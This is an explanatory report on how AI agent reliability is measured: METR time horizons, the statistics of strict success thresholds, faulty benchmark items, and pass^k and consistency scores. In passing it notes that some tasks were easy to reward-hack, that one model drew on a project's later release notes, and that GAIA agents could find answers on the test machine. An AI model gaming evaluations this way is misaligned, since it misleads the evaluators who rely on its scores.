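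Kwa and colleagues also read transcripts of failed runs to see what had improved. In 12 of 31 failed runs, a 2023 version of GPT-4 kept repeating an action that had already failed. The later OpenAI model o1 did this in only 2 of 32. It gave up too early more often, in 16 runs compared with 8 for GPT-4, although the tasks it failed were harder. An agent that notices its mistakes and tries something else will do better on short tasks as well as long ones, which may partly explain why the two horizons grew together.

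### Horizons for successive models

Individual models vary a good deal around the trend lines. When METR published its results for GPT-5, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) compared them with those of earlier models. The table adds Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's 50 percent estimate for Claude Opus 4, and Claude Opus 4.6, the most recent model here with a figure at both success levels.

| Model | Release | 50 percent horizon | 80 percent horizon | Ratio |
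| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 3.9 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 20 minutes | 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1 hour 26 minutes | 20 minutes | 4.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | a little over 1 hour | about 10 |

In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could do hour-long tasks about half the time. The success rate on tasks of that length reached about 80 percent a year later, with Claude Opus 4.6.

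But the last column counts against the view that the two horizons grow together. Between the first row and the last, the 50 percent horizon grew about twelvefold and the 80 percent horizon only four- or fivefold. Taken at face value, these figures show a slowdown at the 80 percent threshold, over a period that the original paper mostly didn't cover.

But nearly all of the widening comes from one model, whose 50 percent horizon is very uncertain. If the true value is near 5.3 hours, the bottom of the interval Cotra reported, and the 80 percent figure is about right, the ratio between the two horizons is around five, similar to GPT-5's.

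The ratio is also sensitive to failures on easy tasks. In the experiment described earlier, where METR changed Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes, the ratio fell to about four, so those failures account for the unusual gap. If they happened because the tasks were faulty, the slowdown is an artefact. But the gap is real if the model was careless, because a strict reliability requirement exists to catch such failures.

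The same flat curve appears in the results for long tasks. METR expected 19 of the software engineering tasks in its suite to take people more than eight hours. According to Cotra, Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably. Such results raise the 50 percent horizon a lot, but are much less useful to an employer who needs the work done every time.

These five models are too few to establish a trend, but they show that the match in the original paper shouldn't be assumed to always hold, and that progress at 80 percent success may have slowed since 2025.

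### Longer tasks and faster growth

METR had to keep rebuilding its test as models improved. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228. It added 73 tasks, dropped 15 and revised 53 others, generally because a description was confusing, the scoring contained an error or the task was easy to reward-hack. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had human completion times for only five of them and estimated the rest.

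On the new task suite, GPT-5's 50 percent horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Because horizons rose for recent models and fell for older ones, estimated growth was faster. The doubling time since 2023 was 131 days on the new tasks, compared with 165 on the old ones, and since 2024 it was 89 days, compared with 109.

These doubling times are all for 50 percent success. Swapping some tasks shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth, so comparing horizons at different success thresholds is worth little unless both come from the same tasks. Comparing the last model in the table above with the first four is also worth little, because its figures come from the new task suite and theirs come from the old one.

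By May 2026 the enlarged suite was also running short of tasks long enough to test the strongest models. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May, it noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. This affects the 50 percent horizon more than the 80 percent one. Given the ratios seen so far, a model with a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours would have an 80 percent horizon of between 1.5 and 4 hours, and 197 of the 228 tasks are shorter than eight hours. Results on the longest tasks still affect the 80 percent horizon through the slope of the curve, but it was probably the better measured of the two for the strongest models of spring 2026.

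On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published the update with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) repeated the update's main figures from the news site The Information. Models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task the best models could complete was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year had been a 50 percent horizon of 24 hours.

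The growth continued mainly on work that a computer can check. Models remained weaker on tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America mentions one such task, scoring philosophical arguments, on which they did worse than people.

The 3.6-month doubling time is strong evidence that progress on checkable tasks has not stalled. It is much weaker evidence about strict requirements, because testing for a slowdown there requires doubling times at both thresholds, measured on the same models and tasks. If the 80 percent horizon is still four to six times shorter than the 50 percent horizon and has doubled as quickly, it now trails by only seven to nine months. If the gap has stayed near the tenfold ratio of Opus 4.6, the delay is about a year. If the gap is still widening, the delay is growing too.

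The much higher 80 percent figures that others cite are not METR measurements. For example, the 26.7 hours that Naam gives for September 2026 is converted from a general index of AI capabilities.

### BRIDGE and other kinds of work

A second source for the 80 percent horizon is *BRIDGE*, a statistical method published in February 2026 by researchers at Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, and other institutions. METR starts with how long tasks take people and then looks at how well AI does on them. BRIDGE instead uses item response theory to estimate each task's difficulty from which models solve it, then converts difficulty into human time using METR tasks with known human times. Each extra unit of difficulty corresponds to about 2.3 times as much human time. This lets the researchers include benchmarks that no one has timed in detail, such as machine-learning competitions and office tasks from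 44 occupations.

The estimated doubling time for the 50 percent horizon is about six months, close to METR's original figure. When the 50 percent horizon is two hours, the 80 percent horizon is about 40 minutes, and both horizons have similar doubling times.

The similar doubling times in BRIDGE add little independent evidence on the question of thresholds, because they follow largely from an assumption of the method. In BRIDGE, how sharply success falls with difficulty depends only on the task, and models differ only in ability. The method therefore can't represent a model whose success curve is flatter than its predecessor's, which is what a slowdown would look like.

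BRIDGE also simplifies METR's repeated runs by counting a task as solved if the model succeeds in at least half of its attempts. A task solved five times out of eight therefore counts the same as one solved every time. As a result, BRIDGE's 80 percent horizon mostly reflects how many tasks a model can usually do, and is very weak evidence of whether the model can repeat a success reliably. BRIDGE is better evidence that the exponential trend at 50 percent doesn't depend on how METR analyses its data.

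METR found similar exponential trends in other domains, but with very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude. A company could therefore be waiting for AI to handle its hour-long tasks because AI has shorter horizons in its field than in software, whatever success rate the company requires.

Three checks by Kwa and colleagues support the same point within software. The first used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source projects. Time horizons on this benchmark doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. Part of that difference may be spurious, because the benchmark's time estimates are for an engineer who already knows the code. They may therefore understate how long an outsider needs, especially on the easier problems.

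How long a task takes a person depends heavily on how well they know the code. METR tested agents on a small set of its own software changes, which took outside contractors five to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. The agents' success rates were in line with the contractors' times, but lower than the maintainers' times predicted. An employer who measures tasks by how long its experienced staff take will see a time horizon several times shorter than the published one, at both 50 and 80 percent success.

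As a third check, Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks for messiness, using 16 features that make real work harder than a test, such as limited resources or an environment that changes while the agent is working. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on the messier and cleaner halves, with no sign of a plateau on the messier half. However, even the messier tasks had automatic scoring. METR later found that performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result, which raises the quality threshold.

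### Why METR publishes no 99 percent horizon

Many employers would care more about a 95 or 99 percent horizon than about the published 50 and 80 percent horizons. METR gives several reasons for not reporting the 99 percent figure. Measuring it accurately would require many more very short tasks, which are harder to design and to time people on. The result would also depend much more on analysis choices and on any broken tasks.

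If GPT-5's fitted curve held at higher success rates, its 95 percent horizon would be a little under four minutes and its 99 percent horizon about half a minute. The tasks in METR's original suite change from single-step actions to small projects at half a minute, and Kwa and colleagues noted a jump in success rates there. A smooth curve is therefore least trustworthy near the 99 percent horizon. Kwa and colleagues concluded that they couldn't confidently measure even a 95 percent horizon with their data.

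METR's expectation that these stricter horizons follow a similar trend is therefore an inference from looser thresholds. In log-odds, the distance from 50 to 80 percent is 1.4. The distance from 80 to 95 percent is 1.6, and from 80 to 99 percent it is 3.2, more than twice the distance over which METR has compared the trends. The inference is reasonable if success curves keep their shape as models improve. A small, constant rate of careless errors would invalidate it, and the effect would appear at 99 percent long before it appeared at 80.

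## Statistical evidence: whether a 95 percent figure can be measured

A system that meets a strict requirement rarely fails, so a tester needs many tasks to distinguish it from one that falls just short. If a system's true success rate on some kind of task is 95 percent, its chance of completing n different tasks in a row is 0.95^n, which first drops below 5 percent at n = 59. A tester therefore needs 59 successes without a failure to show with 95 percent confidence that a system succeeds more than 95 percent of the time. An 80 percent threshold requires 14 successes, and a 99 percent threshold requires 299. If the system fails once, the tester needs 93 tasks in total to show that it exceeds 95 percent, and if it fails twice, the tester needs 124.

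Those are minimums, and good systems will often fail tests that small. A system with a true success rate of 97 percent has only a one-in-six chance of completing 59 tasks without a failure. A tester needs roughly 600 tasks to have an 80 percent chance of showing that such a system beats 95 percent. Most benchmarks are much smaller, and a score of 95 on 100 tasks is compatible with any true rate from about 89 to 98 percent.

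Thomas Kwa, writing for METR, estimated that measuring a 99 percent horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in every band of task length. METR's whole suite has 228 tasks, ranging in length from about a second to 30 hours. According to *How to game the METR plot*, only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered for the leading models of late 2025. A perfect score on 14 tasks is just enough to show a success rate above 80 percent.

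METR fits one curve to tasks of all lengths, which gets more information from them but means that the horizons at different success rates aren't independent measurements. Because the curve has only two parameters, a model that improves on very hard tasks can end up with a flatter curve and a lower 80 percent horizon without getting worse at anything. Kwa wrote that the 80 percent figure began as "kind of an afterthought", and recommended a more flexible curve to anyone with enough tasks to fit one.

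### Why reruns cannot replace new tasks

Running a few tasks many times takes less work than writing new ones. If a system attempts ten tasks six times each and never fails, it has 60 successes, one more than the 59 it needs. But if it always succeeds or always fails on a given task, the 60 runs amount to ten observations, which show only that it can do more than 74 percent of such tasks.

METR's data are fairly close to that extreme. Nguyen and Fithian checked how often all of a system's runs on a task had the same result. This happened 83 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent expected if runs were independent and task length alone set the chance of success. Most reruns therefore add little information about the success rate across tasks, though they show how consistent a system is on each one. The 228 tasks also overlap, since they fall into only 79 families of similar problems.

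Test questions need to be varied because failures cluster in particular kinds of task. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) found that three models, when asked which of two events happened second, nearly always named the first. Each model failed more than 85 percent of new questions in this format. A tester could ask thousands of other reading questions without discovering the problem.

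### Faulty items and false ceilings

If 5 percent of a test's tasks are broken, so that no correct answer passes, a perfect system scores 95 percent. Even a few broken tasks make strict thresholds hard to test. When 2 percent are broken, a perfect system has only a 30 percent chance of completing 59 randomly chosen tasks without a failure. When 1 percent are broken, it has a 5 percent chance of completing 299 without a failure. This is why Kwa wanted far fewer than 1 percent of tasks to be broken.

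Vendrow and colleagues investigated how many of the apparent errors models made on older benchmarks were due to faults in the tests. They took samples from fifteen benchmarks that models had nearly solved, including GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems on which leading models scored about 95 percent. They gave each question to several models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. Where the test was at fault, they corrected the answer or removed the question. They called the cleaned versions "platinum" benchmarks, on which a score of 100 percent should be possible.

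Fourteen of the benchmarks allowed a comparison of errors before and after cleaning. On eight, faulty questions had caused more than half of the apparent errors. The share was 91 percent for HotpotQA, a reading test, 48 percent for GSM8K, and 10 percent for the Winograd questions, which test whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. In one genuine error, most models misread a sentence about someone who stirs coffee with a pen until "it got full of ink".

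The cleaned tests also showed success rates well above 95 percent. Across five kinds of text question, the OpenAI models GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and o1 (at its highest reasoning setting) had average error rates of 6.9, 2.4 and 0.75 percent, a drop of about two thirds from each model to the next. Success rates did not level off at 95 percent on these questions, but the questions are much easier than hour-long projects. The cleaning also missed any faulty question on which every model happened to give the expected answer.

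In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists audited six harder benchmarks and traced 308 apparent errors to their source. The question or reference answer was at fault in 194 cases, the grading in 95 and the model in only 19. After corrections, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 47 to 79 percent on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a test written by academic experts, and from 32 to 87.5 percent on CritPt, a set of research-level problems.

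Part of the first increase comes from how the audit worked. For Humanity's Last Exam, the physicists checked only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt in a separate run, and they removed 86 of the 202 questions in the set. Any faulty questions that the model had passed at least once in that run stayed in. The model averaged about 96 correct answers on the full set and 91 on the reduced one, so its score rose because the test got shorter. Some of the remaining errors were the model's own. On one problem, it found the right intermediate values in all four attempts but combined them wrongly. None of the corrected scores reached 95 percent, though one came within half a point.

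Faulty benchmark problems can make AI progress appear to plateau. On the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, the best score rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in the six months to February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review by engineers of 138 problems that the o3 model did not solve consistently. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4 percent), mostly tests that rejected correct solutions. Those 82 problems make up 16 percent of the benchmark, so a system that relied only on the problem descriptions could hardly have scored above 84 percent, and the leading models were already close to that.

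Experts had screened this benchmark for such faults before its release. Epoch AI put the share of invalid problems lower, at 5 to 10 percent, but even that would make a 95 percent threshold meaningless. Scores can also be too high. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in at least one case it used knowledge of the project's later release notes. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a successor, but the company's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30 percent of that benchmark's tasks were broken too.

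Faulty tasks can lower the strongest systems' scores the most. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work. Of the repaired tasks, 19 were hard ones. Claude Opus 4.6, running in Anthropic's coding scaffold, gained more than ten percentage points from the repairs, while the two weakest agents scored lower. The faults had therefore made the best systems look closer to the others than they were, which would make progress appear to slow near the top.

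Benchmarks can also develop faults after release. Of the 28 tasks, 12 were faulty at least partly because a software package, website or other outside resource had changed. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that errors in older benchmarks reappear in newer ones that reuse their questions. On the repaired Terminal-Bench, more than half of the failed attempts ran out of time, so a longer time limit could raise the success rate without any change in the model.

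### Two meanings of an 80 percent horizon

Even with sound tasks, the 80 percent horizon depends heavily on whether it refers to a task of typical difficulty for its length or to a random task of that length. METR originally estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80 percent horizon at 15 minutes. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss estimated it at about 21 minutes for a typical task and 0.8 minutes for a random one. Moss considered the random-task estimate more useful in practice and argued that METR's 80 percent horizons were roughly ten times too long.

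Kwa replied in the comments that METR's method is closer to the random-task definition because it never calculates a typical difficulty for each task length. METR's estimate for the latest model in Moss's analysis, probably Claude Opus 4.5, was 42 minutes, between Moss's figures of about 110 and 5 minutes.

Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, had built a similar model with the same random-task definition. Barry's 80 percent horizons for recent models were about twice as long as METR's, while Moss's was about an eighth as long. Barry suspected that the difference came from tasks whose human time METR had only estimated, which include most of the longest ones. Moss's model treats errors in those estimates as real variation in difficulty, which lowers the random-task horizon.

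Moss conceded that it was wrong to say METR's method measures typical tasks, but doubted that it measures random ones either. Moss also acknowledged that with so few human times, estimates at 80 percent depend heavily on prior assumptions. The 0.8-minute figure looks too low, since METR found success rates close to 100 percent on the shortest tasks. Still, two competent analysts differed more than tenfold at 80 percent using the same definition and largely the same data. At 95 percent, the hardest tasks of each length have even more influence, so the disagreement would probably be larger.

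Moss also fitted four possible paths for AI ability over time: a straight line, two that could curve upwards, and one that levelled off at a ceiling. All four matched the past data about equally well, but their forecasts were very different. The 50 percent horizon reached a month of human work in September 2028 on the straight line, but almost never reached it on the levelling curve.

Kwa expected that METR's results back to 2019 would favour a straight line or a slight upward curve. When Moss added the older models, the four curves still fitted almost equally well. This means only that the data available in early 2026 couldn't rule out a ceiling. Moss's ceiling applies to overall ability, so it would limit the 50 percent horizon too. In METR's November results, models completed week-long tasks, which is evidence against a ceiling near the level of early 2026.

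### When task length says little about difficulty

Nguyen and Fithian fitted a flexible curve relating human time to difficulty in METR's data, and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. They then tested their models on families of tasks left out of the fit. Both models predicted the results on these tasks better than the best version of METR's logistic model, including at success rates around 80 percent.

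A 95 percent horizon that falls in this flat stretch is very hard to measure precisely. GPT-5's fitted curve puts its 95 percent horizon at about four minutes, but a slight change in ability or in the estimate could change that figure greatly.

The flat stretch can also make steady progress look uneven. As systems improve, their 50 percent horizon crosses it first and grows quickly for a while. The 80 percent horizon crosses later, and the 95 percent horizon later still. The gap between the horizons therefore widens and then narrows, even if ability rises at a constant rate. Someone who looked only at the period when the gap was widening would think progress was slowing at strict thresholds.

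These models can't test for a genuine slowdown, however, because they give every system the same slope. Their basic form is

log-odds of success = a − b × f(log₂(T))

where a is the ability of one system, and the slope b and the difficulty curve f are the same for all of them. When a rises, the log-odds of success rise equally on tasks of every length. In a real slowdown at strict thresholds, success would improve less on short, easy tasks than on long ones, which this equation doesn't allow. If f is a straight line, as in METR's shared-slope version, every horizon must also double at the same speed.

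Equal growth at every threshold is therefore an assumption of these models, so their charts aren't evidence for it. The evidence comes from METR's fits with a separate slope for each system.

### How far the 80 percent horizon moves

In METR's modelling note of March 2026, Barry tested how much the published horizons depend on choices in the analysis. For recent models, reasonable changes to the shape of the curve lowered the 50 percent horizon by up to 35 percent and raised the 80 percent horizon by up to 100 percent. Both shifts narrow the gap between the two horizons.

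One reason is that failures on easy tasks flatten the whole logistic curve, as in the experiment with Opus 4.6 described earlier. This shortens the 80 percent horizon. It can also lengthen the 50 percent horizon of the strongest models, because METR had few very long tasks to constrain that end of the curve.

Errors in task length have a similar effect. Barry estimated that 80 percent of individual human times were within about a factor of three of a task's true length. METR's estimates for tasks without a human time were slightly less accurate. To see how these errors affected the horizons, Barry added more noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to no noise. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.6. The last column extends each logistic curve to 95 percent, which METR did not do.

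| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50 percent horizon | 80 percent horizon | Ratio | Implied 95 percent horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR's standard curve | 12 hours | about 1 hour 10 minutes | 10 | 5 minutes |
| Corrected for noise | 7 hours 38 minutes | 1 hour 16 minutes | 6 | 10 minutes |
| Corrected, private tasks only | 5 hours 20 minutes | 1 hour 1 minute | 5 | 9 minutes |
| Corrected, same slope for all models | 7 hours 51 minutes | 1 hour 30 minutes | 5 | 14 minutes |

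The ratio matters because the tenfold gap between Opus 4.6's horizons was the main sign of a slowdown at 80 percent since 2025. Any of these corrections brings the ratio close to GPT-5's 5.5. The last row is weaker evidence because a shared slope makes the ratio the same for every model, but the other two corrected rows don't assume a shared slope. Barry stressed that the correction is very uncertain. It would also raise the 80 percent horizons of earlier models, so the ratio may still have grown somewhat.

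The implied 95 percent horizon ranges from 5 to 14 minutes, depending only on the analysis and the tasks it includes. At METR's recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, that difference equals about five months of progress. The whole range lies within the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found.

Until March 2026, a mistaken setting in METR's software also affected comparisons over time. It made every curve slightly too flat, which lowered the 80 percent horizons of all models, especially older ones. Growth at 80 percent may therefore have looked a little faster than it was.

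### Human reliability on the same tasks

People fail long tasks too, so a fixed 95 percent requirement may be stricter than the standard they meet themselves. METR's human testers succeeded just under 95 percent of the time even on actions lasting a few seconds. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, the source of the 444-billion-minute horizon mentioned earlier, uses METR's fitted curve for its human testers. The table compares that curve with the one for GPT-5. The 95 and 99 percent figures come from extending both curves into a range where METR doesn't trust them.

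| Required success rate | METR's human testers | GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 percent | 1 hour 38 minutes | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80 percent | 8 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 95 percent | 30 seconds | 4 minutes |
| 99 percent | 2 seconds | 30 seconds |

By this comparison, GPT-5 was already more dependable than the testers on short tasks in 2025, but the testers did better on long ones because their success rate falls more slowly as tasks get longer. The curve fitted to their results puts their success rate at about 22 percent for 16-hour tasks.

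The essay proposes replacing the fixed threshold with a human-relative horizon, the longest task on which an AI system is at least as reliable as people. This is the length at which the two success curves cross:

log₂(T) = (a_AI − a_human) / (b_AI − b_human)

For GPT-5, a is 4.1 and b is 0.58, while for the testers a is 2.55 and b is 0.39. The two curves cross at about four and a half hours. In this essay's analysis, the human-relative horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50 percent horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period.

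As an AI system's slope approaches the human slope, the denominator in the horizon calculation approaches zero and the horizon grows without limit. Claude Opus 4.5 had a slope of 0.40, almost the same as the testers', which produced a horizon of 444 billion minutes. The essay warns against taking this figure literally.

The result also depends on how good the human testers were. If people could complete 50 percent of 16-hour tasks instead of 22 percent, Opus 4.5's human-relative horizon would drop to 36 minutes. The horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, would fall from 440 minutes to 39, and the two models would swap places in the ranking.

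Humans could plausibly score higher. Ho had already questioned the testers' expertise and effort, and Kwa noted that many of the testers' failures had little to do with the tasks. A fairer comparison would use specialists with strong incentives to get the answer right, who check their work until they are confident in it. METR's data can't show whether such people would succeed on 95 percent of hour-long tasks.

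## Repeated-run tests: average success against consistency

Suppose two AI systems each succeed on 90 percent of their attempts. System A has a 90 percent chance of success on every task, while system B always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth. A benchmark that runs each task once gives them the same score, but a test with eight runs per task shows the difference. System A would succeed in all eight runs on about 43 percent of tasks (0.9^8), compared with 90 percent for system B.

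### pass@k and pass^k

Researchers describe this difference with two measures. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs on a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If p is the per-task success probability, then

pass@k = the average over tasks of 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = the average over tasks of p^k

Testers don't know p, so they run each task n times, count the c successes, and work out what share of the possible groups of k runs would qualify. With C(n, k) as the number of ways to choose k runs from n, the estimates for one task are

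pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

If an agent solves a task in four of five runs, six of the ten pairs of runs contain two successes, so pass^2 is 60 percent. Every pair contains at least one success, so pass@2 is 100 percent.

With a single run, both measures equal the ordinary success rate. For system A they move apart as k grows, while for system B they never change:

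| Runs per task (k) | System A, pass@k | System A, pass^k | System B, both measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90 percent | 90 percent | 90 percent |
| 2 | 99 percent | 81 percent | 90 percent |
| 4 | 99.99 percent | 66 percent | 90 percent |
| 8 | over 99.99 percent | 43 percent | 90 percent |

System B is easier to deploy if the same kinds of task recur, because its owner can try each kind once and assign the ones it fails to people. But if results are easy to check, system A is better, because retrying each failure once raises its success rate to 99 percent, while retrying never helps system B. A user can't tell the two systems apart if every task is new, gets only one attempt, and there is no sign of how hard it is.

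GPT-5 lies between the two. METR ran it six times per task. On tasks near its 50 percent horizon, it always solved about a third, never solved about a third and sometimes solved the rest. These results imply a pass^6 of about 33 percent and a pass@6 of about 67 percent. If GPT-5 had an even chance on every task, those figures would have been 1.6 and 98.4 percent. Most of the variation was therefore between tasks, as in system B, and even perfect selection of the successful runs would have left about a third of the tasks unsolved.

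Six successes in six runs are weak evidence that an agent is dependable on a given task, though. An agent with a 90 percent chance of solving a task will succeed in all six runs 53 percent of the time, and one with a 61 percent chance will do so 5 percent of the time. GPT-5 would probably have failed at least once on some of the tasks it "always" solved if the test had included more runs.

### τ-bench and current scores

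The measure pass^k comes from τ-bench, a benchmark that Yao and colleagues released in 2024. The agent plays a customer-service worker who talks to a simulated customer and uses a company's database to change or cancel bookings or issue refunds. Consistency matters in this job because two customers with the same request should get the same answer. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that approves a refund in three of five attempts and refuses it in the other two, which could expose the company to legal claims.

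The Princeton University group behind that paper has tested many agents on τ-bench and publishes the results in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. The group uses 26 of the 50 original airline tasks, because other researchers found errors in the other 24. In March 2026, Princeton's *Benchmark* page for τ-bench showed that average success was a poor guide to consistency. The most successful of 13 agents completed 83.1 percent of its runs and had the same result in all five runs on 20 of the 26 tasks. Another agent completed 78.5 percent of its runs but had the same result every time on only 13 tasks, so its pass^5 can't have been higher than 50 percent. A third completed only 32.1 percent of its runs but had the same result every time on 18 tasks, and it must have failed all five runs on at least ten of those.

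Newer models have not moved far beyond this level. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a success rate of 79.5 percent on the same 26 tasks. But each task is worth almost four percentage points, so 26 tasks are too few to show whether progress has stopped. They are also too few to show a success rate above 95 percent, which takes 59 tasks.

Other customer-service and office tests give lower figures. In Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*, GPT-5.5 ranked first of 18 models on routine business tasks, with a pass^5 of 52 percent. Toloka sells data and evaluations to AI developers, so it has an interest in finding gaps. If GPT-5.5 had been equally likely to succeed on every task, a pass^5 of 52 percent would have required an average success rate of 88 percent. No model exceeded 70 percent under any of Toloka's scoring methods, so most of GPT-5.5's failures must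 have come from tasks it usually or always failed.

### How the Princeton study measures reliability

Rabanser and colleagues released their study as a preprint in February 2026 and later published the final version at ICML, a machine-learning conference. The final version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Besides τ-bench, it uses GAIA, 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, work with files and reason over several steps. Each question has one correct answer, so scoring is automatic.

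The researchers ran every task five times. They set the model's temperature to zero when the model supported this, which removes the deliberate randomness in how it picks words. They also tested five rewordings of each instruction, made tools fail 20 percent of the time and changed the format of the data the agents received. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

From these results they calculated twelve scores, which they designed to be independent of the success rate. For each task, outcome consistency is

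(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of the five runs that succeeded. An agent scores 1 if it has the same result every time, including if it always fails, and the score approaches 0 as the runs split evenly. Their overall consistency score also covers how similar the agent's actions were from run to run and how much its costs varied. For robustness, they divide the success rate under a disturbance by the normal success rate, so a weak agent loses nothing for being weak. Predictability is one minus the average squared difference between the agent's stated confidence and the result, with a success counting as 1 and a failure as 0.

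The overall reliability score is the unweighted average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average could hide rare but severe failures.

These scores depend more on the success rate than their design suggests. An agent that always claims to be certain gets a predictability score equal to its success rate, so the score rises as the agent becomes more capable, even if it gets no better at predicting its own mistakes. Outcome consistency can fall as an agent improves. If an agent has the same chance of success on every task and that chance rises from 10 to 50 percent, its consistency score falls from 0.64 to 0, and it returns to 0.64 only when the chance reaches 90 percent.

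### How fast reliability rose

Kahn (2026), citing the preprint in the *Fortune* article *AI agents are getting more capable, but reliability is lagging*, reported that reliability had risen half as fast as the success rate on GAIA, the general benchmark, and one-seventh as fast on customer service. Kahn appears to have swapped the two figures, because the preprint describes moderate gains on τ-bench, the customer service benchmark, and hardly any on GAIA.

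Comparing an early and a late model in the final version supports that reading. The table below combines Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page (an Anthropic model from early 2024), its *Agent* page for GPT-5.5, and its *Benchmark* page for GAIA. Some figures are derived from the tracker's averages over the two benchmarks, and the last row is calculated from the others.

| | GAIA, Claude 3 Haiku | GAIA, GPT-5.5 | τ-bench, Claude 3 Haiku | τ-bench, GPT-5.5 |
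| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success rate | 12.9 percent | 62.8 percent | 20.5 percent | 79.5 percent |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| Consistency | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Outcome consistency alone | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Predictability | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.84 |
| Robustness | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| pass^2 (calculated) | 8 percent | 50 percent | 13 percent | 74 percent |

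Between these two models, reliability rose about a fifth as much as the success rate on GAIA and about a third as much on τ-bench. The models come from different companies, so these differences are only a rough guide to the trend.

The ratios also understate the progress in reliability, because it started near 0.7 and had little room to rise, while the success rates started below 21 percent. A fairer comparison is how much of the distance to a perfect score each measure covered. On τ-bench, reliability covered 63 percent of that distance and the success rate 74 percent, which is a small gap. On GAIA, reliability covered 32 percent and the success rate 57 percent, so reliability did lag there.

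Most of the gain on both benchmarks was in predictability, and some of that would have come from the higher success rate alone. But Rabanser and colleagues found real progress in calibration, meaning recent models' average confidence is closer to their actual success rate. Discrimination, which is how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures, improved much less. On GAIA, it did not improve noticeably and got worse in some recent models.

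Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones. The researchers suggest that more capable models have more ways to approach a problem and so vary more between runs. Agents tended to take similar kinds of action on each run, but in a different order. Models coped well with failing tools, but rewording an instruction could lower their success rate, especially on GAIA.

### A slowdown or a ceiling

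A flat consistency score can conceal a large rise in dependable success, since it gives full credit for dependable failure. With five runs per task, the chance of succeeding twice in a row follows from the published scores:

pass^2 = success rate − (5/16) × (1 − outcome consistency)

On GAIA, outcome consistency fell from 0.84 for Claude 3 Haiku to 0.60 for GPT-5.5, but pass^2, the share of tasks done correctly twice in a row, rose from 8 to 50 percent. A user who needs both runs to be correct is far better off with GPT-5.5, even though it is less consistent. So the "industry-wide plateau" in the Princeton study does not mean that the share of tasks AI can do repeatedly has stopped growing.

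Inconsistency can still shrink a model's lead considerably when runs are repeated. In Princeton's GAIA results, GPT-5.5 beat an agent with a success rate of 54.7 percent and an outcome consistency of 0.76 by eight percentage points on single runs, but by only three on pass^2, which requires success on both of two runs. The lead would probably shrink further with more runs. Once success rates pass 50 percent, a model that improves evenly across tasks should also become more consistent. Princeton reported that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors, which is therefore a bad sign.

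These results cover one generation of models on one open-ended benchmark, with a single scaffold. The researchers also had to repair that scaffold, because agents could find GAIA's answers in a file on the test machine or on websites that host them. If some older scores still come from the unrepaired version, they are too high and progress has been faster than it looks. The newest models in the tracker date from mid-2026, so it doesn't cover GPT-6 Astra and its contemporaries.

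The study's preprint contained a formula error that gave a task a consistency score of zero unless all five runs had the same result. An agent that succeeded four times out of five scored the same as one that succeeded three times, which hid partial improvements. This resembles the all-or-nothing scoring in the dispute over emergent abilities. The corrected formula gives 0.36 for four successes and 0.04 for three, and the researchers still found that reliability lagged.

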